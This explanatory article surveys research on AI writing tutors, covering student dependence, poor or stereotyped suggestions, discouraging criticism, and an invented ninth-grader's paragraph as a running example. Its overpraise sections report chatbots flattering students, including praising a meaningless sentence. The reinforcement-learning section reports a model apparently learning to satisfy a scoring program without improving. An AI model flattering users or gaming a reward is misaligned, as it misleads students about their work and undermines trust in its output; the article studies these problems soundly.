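# Risks of AI writing tutors for students: dependence, harmful suggestions and discouraging feedback

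## What AI writing tutors do and where the risks arise

An AI writing tutor is a program that comments on a student's draft to help the student improve it. It runs on a language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer what a user types. Some tutors are products made for schools, but many are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, into which a student has pasted an essay. A teacher with a hundred essays to mark may need two weeks to return comments, while the program returns them in seconds, at any hour, for as many drafts as the student writes.

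Most of the worry about AI writing tutors comes from their convenience. Students may lean on the program instead of learning to write. Its advice may be bad in ways that a fourteen-year-old cannot spot, its criticism may put students off writing, and the software may make decisions that belong to the writer. How likely these problems are depends a good deal on the kind of help the student is getting.

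### Scoring, commenting and supplying text

Scoring puts a grade or a number on a draft, but a student can't tell from a score of 3 out of 5 what to do next. Commenting gives her something to work on through feedback, meaning praise, criticism or advice that leaves the rewriting to her. Supplying text does some of the rewriting for her by providing wording she could put straight into the draft.

Researchers have long separated scoring from feedback. RAND's *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems* calls the first automated essay scoring and the second automated writing evaluation. The distinction between commenting on text and supplying it matters more now because language models do both easily. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on feedback for fiction writers, treats these as different tasks. A model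 that continues or rewrites a story produces the content itself, while one that gives feedback has to find the problem and explain it well enough for a person to fix it.

In practice, AI feedback can make the corrections for the student. *EFL teachers and feedback fatigue* (Hyland, 2025) reproduces a sample of ChatGPT's supportive feedback on a language learner's paragraph about going to the beach. Nearly every comment on an error contains the corrected phrase, so a student could get through all of the feedback by copying. For example, ChatGPT corrects "It is relax place" to "It is a relaxing place".

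### From essay scores to chatbots

Automated help with writing began about sixty years ago with grading. In 1966 Ellis Page described Project Essay Grade. He accepted that a computer could not measure the real qualities of an essay, which he called "trins", so the program counted "proxes", measurable stand-ins such as the essay's length. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports that the program's scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.71 to 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. The Intelligent Essay Assessor of 1997 compared essays with already graded ones by similarity of meaning and reached 0.90.

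Comments came later, in the 1980s, when programs such as Writer's Workbench began to respond to errors and topic sentences. The testing company ETS put its scoring engine, e-rater, into commercial use in February 1999, according to *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025), and then built a classroom service, Criterion, on top of it. Criterion gives one overall score and feedback under five fixed headings: grammar, usage, mechanics, style, and organization and development (ETS, *How the Criterion Service Works*). Later tools such as Grammarly and the Chinese service Pigai also dealt mostly with language and much less with argument, and even on language they missed a lot. When Zhang and Hyland followed two Chinese students of English through a 16-week semester, the teacher's feedback covered sixteen types of error and Pigai's covered eight.

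Language models removed the fixed headings. A teacher can now describe an assignment and its grading criteria in ordinary English and get comments on thesis, evidence or tone, with no programming. Three products show how differently companies have packaged this for schools:

- Khanmigo, from the nonprofit Khan Academy, includes a Writing Coach that takes students from outline to draft to revision. Khan Academy's *What will my students see when completing a Writing Coach assignment?* states that it will not write any of the essay for them.
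- MagicSchool has a tool that scores a whole class's essays against a rubric (a list of grading criteria) and drafts comments on each. As MagicSchool's *Class Writing Feedback* explains, the teacher can change both before approving them for students.
- Brisk places comments in the margin of a student's Google document, and Brisk Teaching's *How do students use Brisk for feedback* describes a version that students run themselves.

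Little is known about whether such products work. In *What's Out There?*, Circi, Abeysinghe and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI tools for American schoolteachers on behalf of the American Institutes for Research and found no independent evidence of effectiveness for most of them. Most tools also bundled several functions, so a good result for lesson planning, for example, would not show whether the essay comments work.

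Many teenagers already use AI for feedback on their schoolwork. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026 for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Seventy percent used AI for schoolwork, and 40% of those users got feedback from it after writing their own answer, which is a little over a quarter of all American teenagers. The question covered every school subject, so the share who do this with essays is probably smaller. In a Pew survey that asked about writing directly, more than a third of teens said they had used chatbots to edit their own work, according to The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) reports that AI use for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025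 in RAND's panel of middle school, high school and college students.

Among the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey who used AI for schoolwork, 68% used general chatbots, 41% used reading or writing assistants such as Grammarly, and only 14% used tutors like Khanmigo. Few of them, then, used the kind of tool that refuses to write the essay. Many also wanted more than comments: 31% had rewritten an AI answer to sound like themselves, and 25% had used one unchanged.

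### The risks that Rashkin and colleagues name

*Help Me Write a Story* tests how well language models criticise short stories, many of which the researchers had deliberately damaged. A single paragraph on ethical considerations near the end describes what could go wrong when the writer is a student.

Rashkin and colleagues write that these systems should not diminish writers' agency and control over their own creative decisions. Agency here means control over the content, the wording and the timing of help. Rashkin and colleagues also warn that students may use the technology "as a crutch rather than further honing their skills". Feedback could damage the writing, for instance by suggesting material that involves stereotypes or plagiarism, or damage the student's engagement, for instance by being overly harsh.

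The paper names these risks but does not measure them. Its human raters, who had not written the stories, judged whether a comment was specific, whether following it would improve the story, and whether it addressed the story's biggest problem. Nobody revised anything in response to the comments, so the experiment could not have detected dependence or discouragement even if the comments could cause them. The authors leave the investigation of these harms to future work, which they say should also explore qualities such as tone.

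Other researchers list similar risks. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025), in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, reviewed 70 empirical studies of language models in education and found over-reliance and loss of agency among the reported outcomes. They also describe a cascade in which a fault in a model's output affects a student only after the student reads it, interprets it and acts on it. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, argue that the harms can also reinforce one another, because students who doubt their ability rely more on AI, which further lowers their confidence. This is a position paper, and the loop is a hypothesis about students in general, but it suggests why a harsh comment and a habit of copying may be the same problem in some students.

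### One paragraph, from draft to next assignment

The cascade is easier to see with an example. Leon is an invented ninth-grader whose teacher has asked for a paragraph arguing for one change at school. He writes:

> Our school should start at 9 instead of 7:45. Everyone is tired in first period and some people sleep through it. My cousin's school starts at 9 and she says it is way better. Also the buses are always late. So sleep is very important for teenagers.

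The paragraph has a voice and a point. Its main problem is that it is meant to show that school should start later, but its conclusion is that sleep is important. The part about buses is off topic and "way better" is too casual, but those are minor problems.

A student who asks a chatbot for a paragraph to get started risks becoming dependent on it, because the student skips the work of finding something to say.

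Next, someone has to tell the model what to do. A teacher writing for Edutopia describes loading each assignment and its rubric into MagicSchool in advance, so that ninth-graders only had to paste in their drafts. With a general chatbot, Leon writes the instructions himself, and small differences in wording matter. He can get feedback by asking "What is the weakest part of this?", but if he types "Make this better", he will probably get a finished paragraph, including decisions about his argument that he didn't know he was handing over. He can therefore lose agency before he reads any advice. If the instructions or the draft reveal something about who Leon is, the model may respond to that as well as to his writing, which can lead to a kind of stereotyping that the DeepMind paragraph does not mention.

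A good comment on Leon's paragraph might point out that the first sentence is about the timetable and the last is about sleep, and ask what connects them. But the model might object only to "way better", which would be correct but nearly useless. In their tests, Rashkin and colleagues found that models often commented on smaller problems instead of the biggest one. The model might also overpraise the paragraph as wonderfully persuasive, which would give Leon no reason to revise it. Or it might call the paragraph disorganised and unconvincing, which would be partly fair but might make him give up.

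Bad suggestions also arise at this step. Suppose the model proposes a livelier example, with a boy too tired for football practice and a girl too tired to help her mother cook. Leon may not notice the gender stereotypes. Or suppose it offers the sentence "Studies show that later start times improve attendance and grades." Leon has read no such studies. If he pastes the sentence in, he submits a claim he cannot support in words he did not write, and he cannot tell whether they closely follow someone else's.

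Leon can then accept, adapt, reject or ignore each comment, a step researchers call uptake. Some products try to slow this step down. In Brisk Teaching's student tool, Leon would have to click "agree" or "disagree" and explain his choice before closing a comment, whereas a general chatbot requires no explanation. Dependence mostly grows at this step, as students repeatedly accept small suggestions without thinking. They can also lose agency this way, since a student like Leon could accept ten sensible suggestions in a row and end up with an argument he does not hold.

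Suppose Leon revises his last sentence to read "So the school day should start when students are awake enough to learn." This is a clear improvement, since the paragraph now ends with the conclusion it was building toward. He might have thought through the question about sleep and timetables, tried a version that didn't work, and then written this one. Or he might have typed "fix my last sentence" and copied the result. The sentence would be the same either way. Software can catch some copying. Khan Academy's Writing Coach, for example, alerts the teacher when a student pastes more than 15 words into a first draft from anywhere except the student's own outline, but Leon's sentence has only 13 words, too few to trigger the alert.

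Which version of Leon revised that paragraph starts to matter only three weeks later, when the class writes by hand, without devices, about whether the town library should open on Sundays.

### Better texts and better writers

Performance is the quality of the text a person produces with help, and skill is what that person can do without it. In most of life only performance matters, as when someone uses software to make an office memo clearer. A school essay is different because nobody needs the essay itself. The teacher assigns it so that the student will learn by writing it.

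Students learn from writing partly because it is hard. The cognitive psychologist Ronald Kellogg concluded that drafting a basic persuasive essay taxes the mind about as much as digging a ditch taxes the body, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What do students lose when they stop writing?*. A writer has to keep a plan, a sentence and a reader in mind at once. An AI tutor that takes care of spelling may free a student to think about the argument, but if it supplies the argument too, the student has little left to practise.

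A better draft doesn't necessarily mean that the student has become a better writer. Hyland asks whether automated feedback produces "better writers or just better texts", and cites Stevenson and Phakiti's (2019) finding that second-language students who used automated writing evaluation made fewer errors in successive drafts of the same piece, but the learning did not carry over to other tasks. Chatbots can widen the gap between the quality of the text and the student's own skill because they can improve far more than grammar. OECD (2026) notes several studies in which students with general-purpose AI produced better work than their peers, then lost that advantage or fell behind in exams without it.

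Help with a draft can support learning, since students who do the revision themselves are practicing writing. Hyland also describes studies in which students who worked actively with AI feedback, comparing drafts and reflecting on their mistakes, improved as writers. The OECD finds that tools designed to teach tend to produce lasting gains. Finding out whether AI help benefits or harms a given group's learning requires evidence other than their revised drafts.

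Two kinds of test can show whether a student's own writing has improved. In an unaided test, the student writes without AI. A transfer test checks whether the improvement carries over from the draft that received comments to a new task. If Leon rewrote his start-time paragraph from memory without AI, he might only be remembering a good sentence. If he wrote about the library with the chatbot open, the chatbot might be doing the work again. The handwritten library paragraph meets both conditions. Even then, his teacher could not credit the tutor with any progress, since ninth-graders improve over a term anyway. To do that, she would need a comparable group of students who had practised without the tutor and then sat the same test.

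## How well an AI tutor judges a draft

An AI writing tutor can help Leon only if it finds what is wrong with his paragraph. Testing whether it can do this is hard because readers disagree about what is wrong with most pieces of writing. Rashkin and colleagues got around this problem by damaging the stories in their test, so that each had at least one known fault that a good comment should mention.

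### Stories with planted faults

The researchers started with 326 very short stories from public datasets, many of them everyday anecdotes or fables, and made three damaged copies of each. For the first, software translated the story into German and back ten times, which garbles the grammar and sometimes the meaning. For the second, they swapped two neighbouring sentences, and for the third, they deleted a sentence at random. In one story, a family in Italy asks a stranger to take their photograph. The story continues, "They obliged." After ten round trips through German, this became "You hesitated." In the copy with a deletion, the sentence about the stranger is missing, so "they" refers to nobody.

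With the originals, this made 1,304 stories. Eight language models commented on every story under four instructions, each given once with two worked examples and once without, producing 83,456 pieces of feedback. People rated 1,920 of these, with three raters for each. The raters had to write their own comment on a story before they saw the model's.

Three of the ratings matter most here, each scored from 0 to 1. For correctness, raters judged whether the comments addressed real weaknesses in the story. They also judged whether at least one comment would fix what they considered the story's biggest problem. For damaged stories, they then saw the original and judged whether the feedback matched the damage.

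| Model | Correctness | Biggest problem | Planted damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz 7B | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Bloomz 176B | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Apart from the two Bloomz models, the models mostly made correct comments, but they were less good at finding the biggest problem and worst at finding the damage. The Bloomz models did badly on all three.

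The researchers scored feedback as zero for the biggest problem if a rater saw no big problem in the story. This lowers the biggest-problem scores for undamaged stories, regardless of the quality of the feedback. The gap between these scores and the correctness scores is often smaller for damaged stories. Averaged over all eight models, stories damaged by translation scored 0.77 for correctness and 0.71 for the biggest problem, while those with deleted sentences scored 0.67 and 0.55.

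It matters more for a student that feedback could get full marks for one useful comment anywhere in it. Models that wrote a bulleted list scored 0.68 or 0.72 on the biggest problem, depending on the instruction. Models told that the text had one problem and asked to find it scored 0.44, so much of the success seems to have come from raising many possible problems. The raters could pick out the important comment in a list because they had already decided what was wrong with the story. Leon hasn't, and his sensible question "What is the weakest part of this?" is close to the instruction that led to the lowest score.

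The models also had trouble identifying what was missing from a text. Their feedback scored 0.58 for matching the damage after translation, but only 0.37 after a deletion. In one fable, a lynx catches a bat and refuses to spare it because she is the enemy of all birds. Later a second lynx catches the bat, and the bat escapes "once again" at the end, although the text never describes a first escape. The model commented that the story contradicts itself about what the lynx hunts. Leon's paragraph has a similar gap, because nothing in it connects the timetable to sleep.

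### What "perfect as-is" was worth

Every instruction told the model to reply "The text is perfect as-is" if the story had no problems. The precision of that verdict is the share of "perfect" replies that went to undamaged stories. Only one of each story's four versions is undamaged, so a model that gave the verdict at random would have a precision of 0.25.

Across the eight models, 23% of replies to undamaged stories called the story perfect, as did 21% of replies to stories with a deleted sentence, 15% for swapped sentences and 13% for translation. For every 100 replies of each kind, then, the models call 72 stories perfect, and only 23 of those are undamaged, so the precision is 23/72, or 0.32. Individual models ranged from 0.24 for the smaller Bloomz, which is no better than chance, to 0.52 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even the best model was wrong almost half the time when it called a story perfect.

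Some stories are still good after losing a sentence, though, and the raters agreed with 42% of the "perfect" verdicts on stories that had lost one. They agreed with only 58% of the verdicts on undamaged stories, and they often disagreed with one another about what was good enough. If we go by the raters instead of the planted damage, GPT-4's verdict was right 57% of the time. That is better than its precision of 0.40, but still not reliable enough for a student to depend on.

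Some models also made the opposite mistake of finding fault with undamaged stories. The Gemma and Gemini models called a story perfect in fewer than one reply in ten. Across all the models, suggestions for undamaged stories were less often correct than suggestions for damaged ones, and some models criticized fables as unrealistic because the animals talked. A student with a good draft could spend hours on unnecessary changes.

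### Newer models and real student writing

Rashkin and colleagues collected this feedback in May and December 2024. The models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would handle a five-sentence story. Most later studies use real student writing, which has no deliberately planted faults, so researchers compare the models' comments with teachers' comments.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,021 comments that 61 American teachers had written on middle and high school essays with comments from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Mechanical fixes, such as correcting a spelling or starting a new paragraph, appeared in 48% of the teachers' comments and 73% of the models'. The teachers made the correction for the student in 25% of their comments, compared with 56% for the models. The models less often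 asked students to connect two ideas, explain why something matters or judge whether a passage works. When the researchers asked for more varied comments, the models used a wider vocabulary but asked students to do nearly the same kinds of work.

In one of the researchers' side-by-side examples, a teacher commenting on an essay about censorship in libraries pointed out that a sentence undercut the argument just before it, because it implied that age didn't matter after all. Of nine sampled comments from Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same essay, five were about the spelling of "separate". The researchers chose their examples from the assignments with the widest gaps. They had also asked the model for many alternative comments, so no student would receive exactly that list.

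The way Tan and colleagues filtered the comments put some of the teachers' work at a disadvantage. To keep bad feedback out of the comparison, they had three small language models judge whether each comment was understandable, accurate and relevant, and a larger model settled most of the disputes. Comments from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 100% on every criterion, while the teachers' comments scored between 88% and 91%. The researchers then read 448 rejected teacher comments. Some deserved rejection, such as "same comment as earlier", but the models had also rejected warm personal praise, corrections as short as "comma after to", and comments about contradictions that are only noticeable when reading the whole essay.

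The models seldom wrote comments of that last kind. Teachers may have made more of them than the percentages suggest, since the comparison covers only comments that passed the filter, although the rejected short corrections would have the opposite effect. The models' perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they look. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of feedback with those of 321 Japanese high school students and found that the models overrated highly detailed feedback. The feedback was on biology questions, but essay comments can also be too detailed.

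In the story experiment, people commented more on spelling and grammar than the models did, so models don't always focus more on such errors. The models asked for changes of style and for more or less detail. The two studies may differ because students' essays give a model far more errors to correct than short published stories do. In both studies, people paid more attention than the models to how the parts of a text fit together.

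*SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' feedback overlapped with instructors' feedback on 564 drafts from university writing courses. The researchers split all the feedback into single points and paired each of the model's points with the most similar one from the instructor. The resulting F1 score falls when the model makes points the instructor didn't make and when it misses points the instructor did make. A perfect match would score 1, and none of the 74 combinations of models and settings scored above 0.4. Two instructors wouldn't match perfectly either, so these scores don't mean that most of the models' comments were bad. But the match got worse as the models made more comments. Long lists did well in the story experiment because one hit was enough, whereas here every extra comment the instructor hadn't made counted against the model.

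Another paper from the same University of Pittsburgh group, *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of AI feedback that missed a draft's main problem. A student had written a long, affectionate paragraph about obsessions shared with a twin, including the musical *Hamilton* and a set of superhero shows. The teacher praised the details, then asked what central idea they added up to and who the essay was for. One model wanted more varied sentences, another objected to the repeated "I love", and a third asked for more specific details, though the paragraph already had plenty. None of the six models adjusted its feedback to the stage of the draft and the level of the student as the teachers did, though these were mostly small or older models.

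### Training a model to give better feedback

In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) tried to fix the problem by training. They used the human ratings from the story experiment to build three programs that score feedback on whether it finds the biggest problem (priority), is specific to the story (specificity), and would improve the story if followed (actionability).

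The model being trained then writes eight versions of its feedback on a story. The programs score each version, and the average of the three scores is its reward. Training makes the model more likely to write feedback like the versions that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write feedback like the rest. The method needs stories but no examples of ideal feedback, so it is easy to repeat.

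Five people with writing or editing experience rated the models' output from 1 to 5. For overall constructiveness, Google's small Gemma model scored 3.55 before training and 3.69 after it, while a version trained only on actionability scored 4.01. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, scored 3.19, which was lower than Gemma's score even before training.

On the stories from the original experiment, training raised the scoring program's average for priority from 0.67 to 0.93, and the average also rose a good deal on two other collections. But human ratings for priority barely changed, from 4.23 to 4.24. The priority program was the worst of the three at predicting human ratings. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to write feedback that scores well with the program without finding many more of the biggest problems. Oddly, the version trained only on actionability did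 improve in human ratings for priority, to 4.45.

Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that ready-to-use solutions also carry the risk of dependence. They left out the fourth question from the story experiment, whether the model praises appropriately, because only that one dataset allowed them to test it. *FeedEval* (2026) describes a program that scores essay feedback for specificity, helpfulness and validity so that developers can keep the best feedback. The program was better than GPT-5.1 at telling good feedback from bad, but its three criteria don't cover praise either.

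### Overpraise and how to measure it

Overpraise is praise that the writing doesn't deserve. Calling a damaged story perfect is a crude example, but more often a chatbot opens with a compliment and then makes suggestions. Agostini and Picasso (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, had seven models from 2024 assess 35 lesson plans by groups of trainee teachers. All 245 replies contained praise, while no model corrected errors in more than five of the 35 plans. This doesn't prove overpraise, since most lesson plans have something good in them, but trainees learn very little from a compliment if every plan gets one.

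Some of this praise comes from instructions given by the people who set up the tool. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) studied a platform that gave GPT-4's feedback on a mock statistics exam in Munich. The model had standing instructions to "consistently use positive, motivating language". If the tone is always positive, a student can't use it to tell which answers were good. About 7% of the 2,389 pieces of feedback contained errors, even though the model had the correct answers, which an essay tutor doesn't have.

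Training can also produce overpraise. After the initial training on text, companies usually train a model further on human preferences. People pick the better of two replies, a second program learns to predict their choices, and companies then train the model to write replies that this program scores highly. Someone who has just shared an essay may well prefer the reply that calls it strong, and even a paid rater may mistake warmth for quality. If enough people choose this way, compliments raise the score however good or bad the draft is. The same weakness probably inflated Gemma's priority scores. Researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter or agree with users sycophancy.

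Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, worked out a way to measure the flattery separately from the agreement. A program goes through a reply sentence by sentence and gives each piece of praise an intensity between 0 and 1. "That's correct" gets very little, and a remark about an exceptionally insightful observation gets a lot. The sum is the observed praise, P. The warranted praise, W, depends on how good the contribution is compared with what one would expect from that person, so a five-year-old who solves an easy sum warrants more praise than an engineer who does. The excess is

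excess praise = max(0, P − W)

which means that a reply with too little praise simply scores zero. The full measure does this separately for praise of the person, of the effort and of the work, then combines the three using weights fitted to human judgments.

Suppose a chatbot tells Leon that his paragraph is wonderfully persuasive, with an intensity of 0.8, and that its reasoning is nuanced, with an intensity of 0.6. P is then 1.4. If a ninth-grader's paragraph of this standard warrants 0.5, the excess is 0.9. (These numbers are invented.)

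By this measure, 12% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15% from GPT-5.4 contained excessive praise, compared with 29% for Qwen3 30B and 32% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates differed greatly between subjects. Claude overpraised in about 1% of replies on economics and even fewer on chemistry, but in 42% of replies to moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 did so in 54%. A persuasive essay is more like moral reasoning than chemistry, because there is no single right answer to check it against. But the researchers did not test student essays, so the rate for those could be higher or lower.

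The models did worse when asked for an opinion. Adding "What do you think?" to the same contribution raised GPT-5.4's rate from 7% to 15% and Qwen's from 20% to 38%. Students who paste in a draft are usually asking a very similar question.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also sorted the replies into ten groups by how much praise was warranted. About 200 times as much praise was warranted in the top group as in the bottom one, but GPT-5.4 gave only about four times as much. The exact figures depend on the researchers' formula for warranted praise, and people disagree about how much is warranted. Two teachers with more than 30 years in the classroom agreed only moderately about which replies gave too much praise. Still, the researchers' measure matched the teachers' judgments better than GPT-5.4 did when asked to judge the replies directly.

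For Leon, the narrow range matters more than the average. If the tutor calls both his first draft and a much better second draft "wonderfully persuasive", he can't tell that the second is better, and the praise for the first gave him no reason to revise it. Agostini and Picasso cite an older argument by the education researchers John Hattie and Helen Timperley that generic praise also draws students' attention away from the work. These studies did not track whether students revised less after being overpraised, so the harm is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Some students would also be harmed more than others if the amount of praise varied with their race or gender.

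### Praise that is specific and earned

A tutor that never praised would also cause problems, since severe criticism can discourage students, and a student who doesn't know which parts of a draft work may cut them. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes Writor, a feedback tool that borrows its approach from university writing centres. It ties each compliment to something the writer did, for instance by saying that the last sentence clearly summarises the paragraph, and it gives slightly more suggestions than compliments. Participants in every professional group rated this balance above the other qualities of the feedback, but their ratings don't show whether it improved anyone's writing.

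A tutor giving Leon this kind of praise might say that students sleeping through first period is his best evidence, because a reader can picture it. He would then know to keep that sentence when he cuts the one about the buses.

Training a model on teachers' comments does not seem to be enough to teach it to judge a draft well. Two small models that Tan and colleagues trained this way praised more often than the teachers did and relied on stock phrases such as "Great start!"

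Praise can also be specific when the writing doesn't deserve it. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a meaningless sentence, "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance." The model replied that the tension between "jumble" and "balance" was "genuinely interesting". This compliment quotes the writer's words and names a particular effect, so it would pass most tests of specificity. A teacher could use the method of the story experiment to check whether a tutor's praise is deserved, by deleting a key sentence from a good paragraph, submitting both versions, and seeing whether the compliments change.

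## How accepting suggestions can replace practice

Researchers who study writing divide revision into several mental steps. In the 1980s Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia proposed that writers compare the text on the page with the text they had in mind, diagnose any mismatch, and then change the text. As Becker explains in *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*, Linda Flower, John Hayes and their colleagues added a step between the diagnosis and the change, in which the writer decides whether to ignore the problem, repair it or rewrite the whole passage.

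This process can be divided into five steps: noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing it, thinking of alternatives, choosing one, and checking whether it worked.

Inexperienced writers seem to struggle most with the first two. In one of Bereiter and Scardamalia's studies, elementary school children diagnosed problems in their own sentences by picking cards with ready-made comments. 74% thought this made writing easier, but the children couldn't explain their choices, and their revisions usually didn't improve the text.

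Flower and her colleagues asked students, teachers and professional writers to turn a coach's letter about college sports, which contained planted problems, into a handout for first-year students. The expert writers noticed only 58% of the problems but removed 91%, because experts who find one large problem or many small ones often rewrite the passage, which removes the others too. The students noticed fewer problems and added new ones as they rewrote. Experts can skip a diagnosis because they already know how to write the better version.

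### Four ways to help with one sentence

Leon argues that school should start at 9, but he ends his paragraph with "So sleep is very important for teenagers." A tutor could help him with that sentence in at least four ways.

| Kind of help | What Leon reads | Steps left to Leon |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "What should a reader conclude from this paragraph?" | Diagnosing, thinking of alternatives, choosing, checking |
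| Diagnosis | "You argue for a later start, but you conclude that sleep matters." | Thinking of alternatives, choosing, checking |
| Options | Three possible last sentences | Choosing, checking |
| Rewrite | "For all these reasons, our school should start at 9." | Checking |

Even the question gives Leon some help in finding the problem, because it hints that the ending needs another look. A teacher's comment does the same, so a student who revises only after feedback, whoever gives it, gets little practice at finding problems alone.

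In all four cases, Leon has to check the suggestion himself, but he can easily accept it without doing so. For example, "all these reasons" in the last row's rewrite mistakenly includes the late buses, which are not a reason to start school later. To notice this, Leon would have to think about which of his sentences support his claim, which is much the same thinking he avoided by accepting the rewrite.

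### Cognitive offloading

In psychology, cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head to reduce the mental work a task requires. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* gives the examples of putting a doctor's appointment in a phone calendar and setting an alarm for a cake in the oven.

According to *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people rely more on a tool when it takes less time or physical effort to use, and more on their own memory when it takes more. Accepting a suggested sentence takes one click, while writing a better one might take a student ten minutes.

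Offloading can also help students learn. Favero and colleagues point out that calculators and diagrams free attention for harder thinking, but that this only benefits students who then do that thinking. Delikoura and colleagues describe the risk in terms of germane load, the productive effort of connecting new knowledge to what one already knows. A tool that simplifies a task may remove some of this effort along with the drudgery, because students never need to stop and think.

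ASCD's *When Are AI Shortcuts Bad for Student Writing?* (2026), a research summary for teachers, describes a German experiment in which this may have happened. University students researched the risks of nanoparticles in sunscreen using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. Those with ChatGPT found the task much easier, but their written answers were less accurate and less nuanced. However, they used it to find information, not to get comments on a draft.

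### The experiment behind "metacognitive laziness"

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, which for a writer includes planning, tracking progress and judging whether a draft does what the assignment asks. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "metacognitive laziness" for students' dependence on AI for this work. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) list some of the tasks students hand over, such as reviewing the task criteria and assessing a draft against the rubric. They argue that students need to do these tasks themselves to be able to judge their writing independently.

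In the summer of 2023, Fan and colleagues had 117 university students spend two hours reading about education and AI and writing an essay on what education might look like in 2035. English was a second language for all of them. They then had an hour to revise, and the help they received depended on their randomly assigned group.

| Group | Students | Help during revision |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 30 | None |
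| ChatGPT | 35 | A GPT-4 chatbot set up to advise on the essay but not write it |
| Human expert | 25 | Live chat with an experienced teacher of academic writing |
| Checklist | 27 | Automated feedback on spelling, grammar, style, originality and structure |

The ChatGPT group's essays improved by about two points more than each of the other groups' essays. But the groups did not differ significantly on a ten-question test about AI in education, or on a second test of whether they could apply their knowledge to AI in healthcare. They also reported similar interest and effort.

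The evidence for laziness comes from records of the students' clicks and keystrokes. Students with ChatGPT mostly went back and forth between the chatbot and their essay. Those without help more often went from their essay to the readings or the instructions, and those with a human expert more often moved between the instructions and evaluating their own work. Only the checklist group evaluated its work significantly more often than the control group.

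These records are weaker evidence than the term "metacognitive laziness" suggests. The ChatGPT group opened the instructions and rubric more often than the control group did, and planned and monitored about as much. The groups differed mainly in the order of their actions. A student who returns to the chatbot after every change may have stopped judging the essay, or may have judged it and want a second opinion, and the clicks would look the same. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no established way to measure metacognitive laziness. *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence* (AlphaGalileo, 2026) reports that a team from Hong Kong and Monash University published a first attempt to measure it in May 2026.

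Copying may partly explain the higher essay scores. Fan and colleagues noticed some students pasting in example sentences from ChatGPT, even though the researchers had set it up to give only advice. ASCD writes in its summary that "many" students did this, but Fan and colleagues do not give a number. If pasting was common, the ChatGPT group's scores partly measure ChatGPT's writing.

The experiment also did not test whether anyone's writing skill had suffered. Both tests covered AI, and neither involved writing. The ChatGPT group learned about as much as the group that had no help, so the results show a gain in performance without a matching gain in knowledge, but not a loss of knowledge.

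### When less effort teaches more

Most worries about offloading assume that less effort means less learning. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) say they think this assumption is incomplete, though young Americans largely share it. They report an October 2025 Gallup survey of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, in which 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier and 62% that it makes people learn less.

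In their model, AI may reduce a student's effort, which by itself reduces learning. It may also improve the learning environment, which determines how much the student learns from a given amount of effort. Whether the student ends up more skilled depends on which effect is larger.

Lira and colleagues do not give a formula, but a simple one shows how this could work. Suppose that learning equals effort multiplied by what each minute of effort teaches. If a tutor cuts Leon's effort by 30% but each minute teaches him 50% more, he learns 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as much as before, a gain of 5%. If each minute teaches him only 20% more, he learns 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 times as much, a loss of 16%. (These numbers are invented.)

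In experiments by Lira and colleagues, adults who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool put in less effort than those who practised alone, but wrote better letters afterwards without it. Adults who only looked at an AI-revised letter did just as well as those who practised with the tool. Lira and colleagues attribute the improvement to seeing examples. Advice such as "less is more" is hard to follow until someone shows you your own wordy paragraph at half the length.

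On this view, Leon could learn something from the finished rewrite even though it leaves him the least to do. He could compare "our school should start at 9" with his own ending and see that a conclusion should return to the main claim. But the adults had just been taught five principles of professional writing, which the revised letters then illustrated. Leon has had no lesson on conclusions, and he may think the new sentence is better because it sounds more formal.

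Examples may also teach some skills better than others. Lira and colleagues note that the answer to a maths problem often doesn't show how anyone reached it, whereas a revised letter shows the principles at a glance. An argument seems to fall in between, because Leon can see that a rewritten conclusion fits but not how the writer worked out the paragraph's argument.

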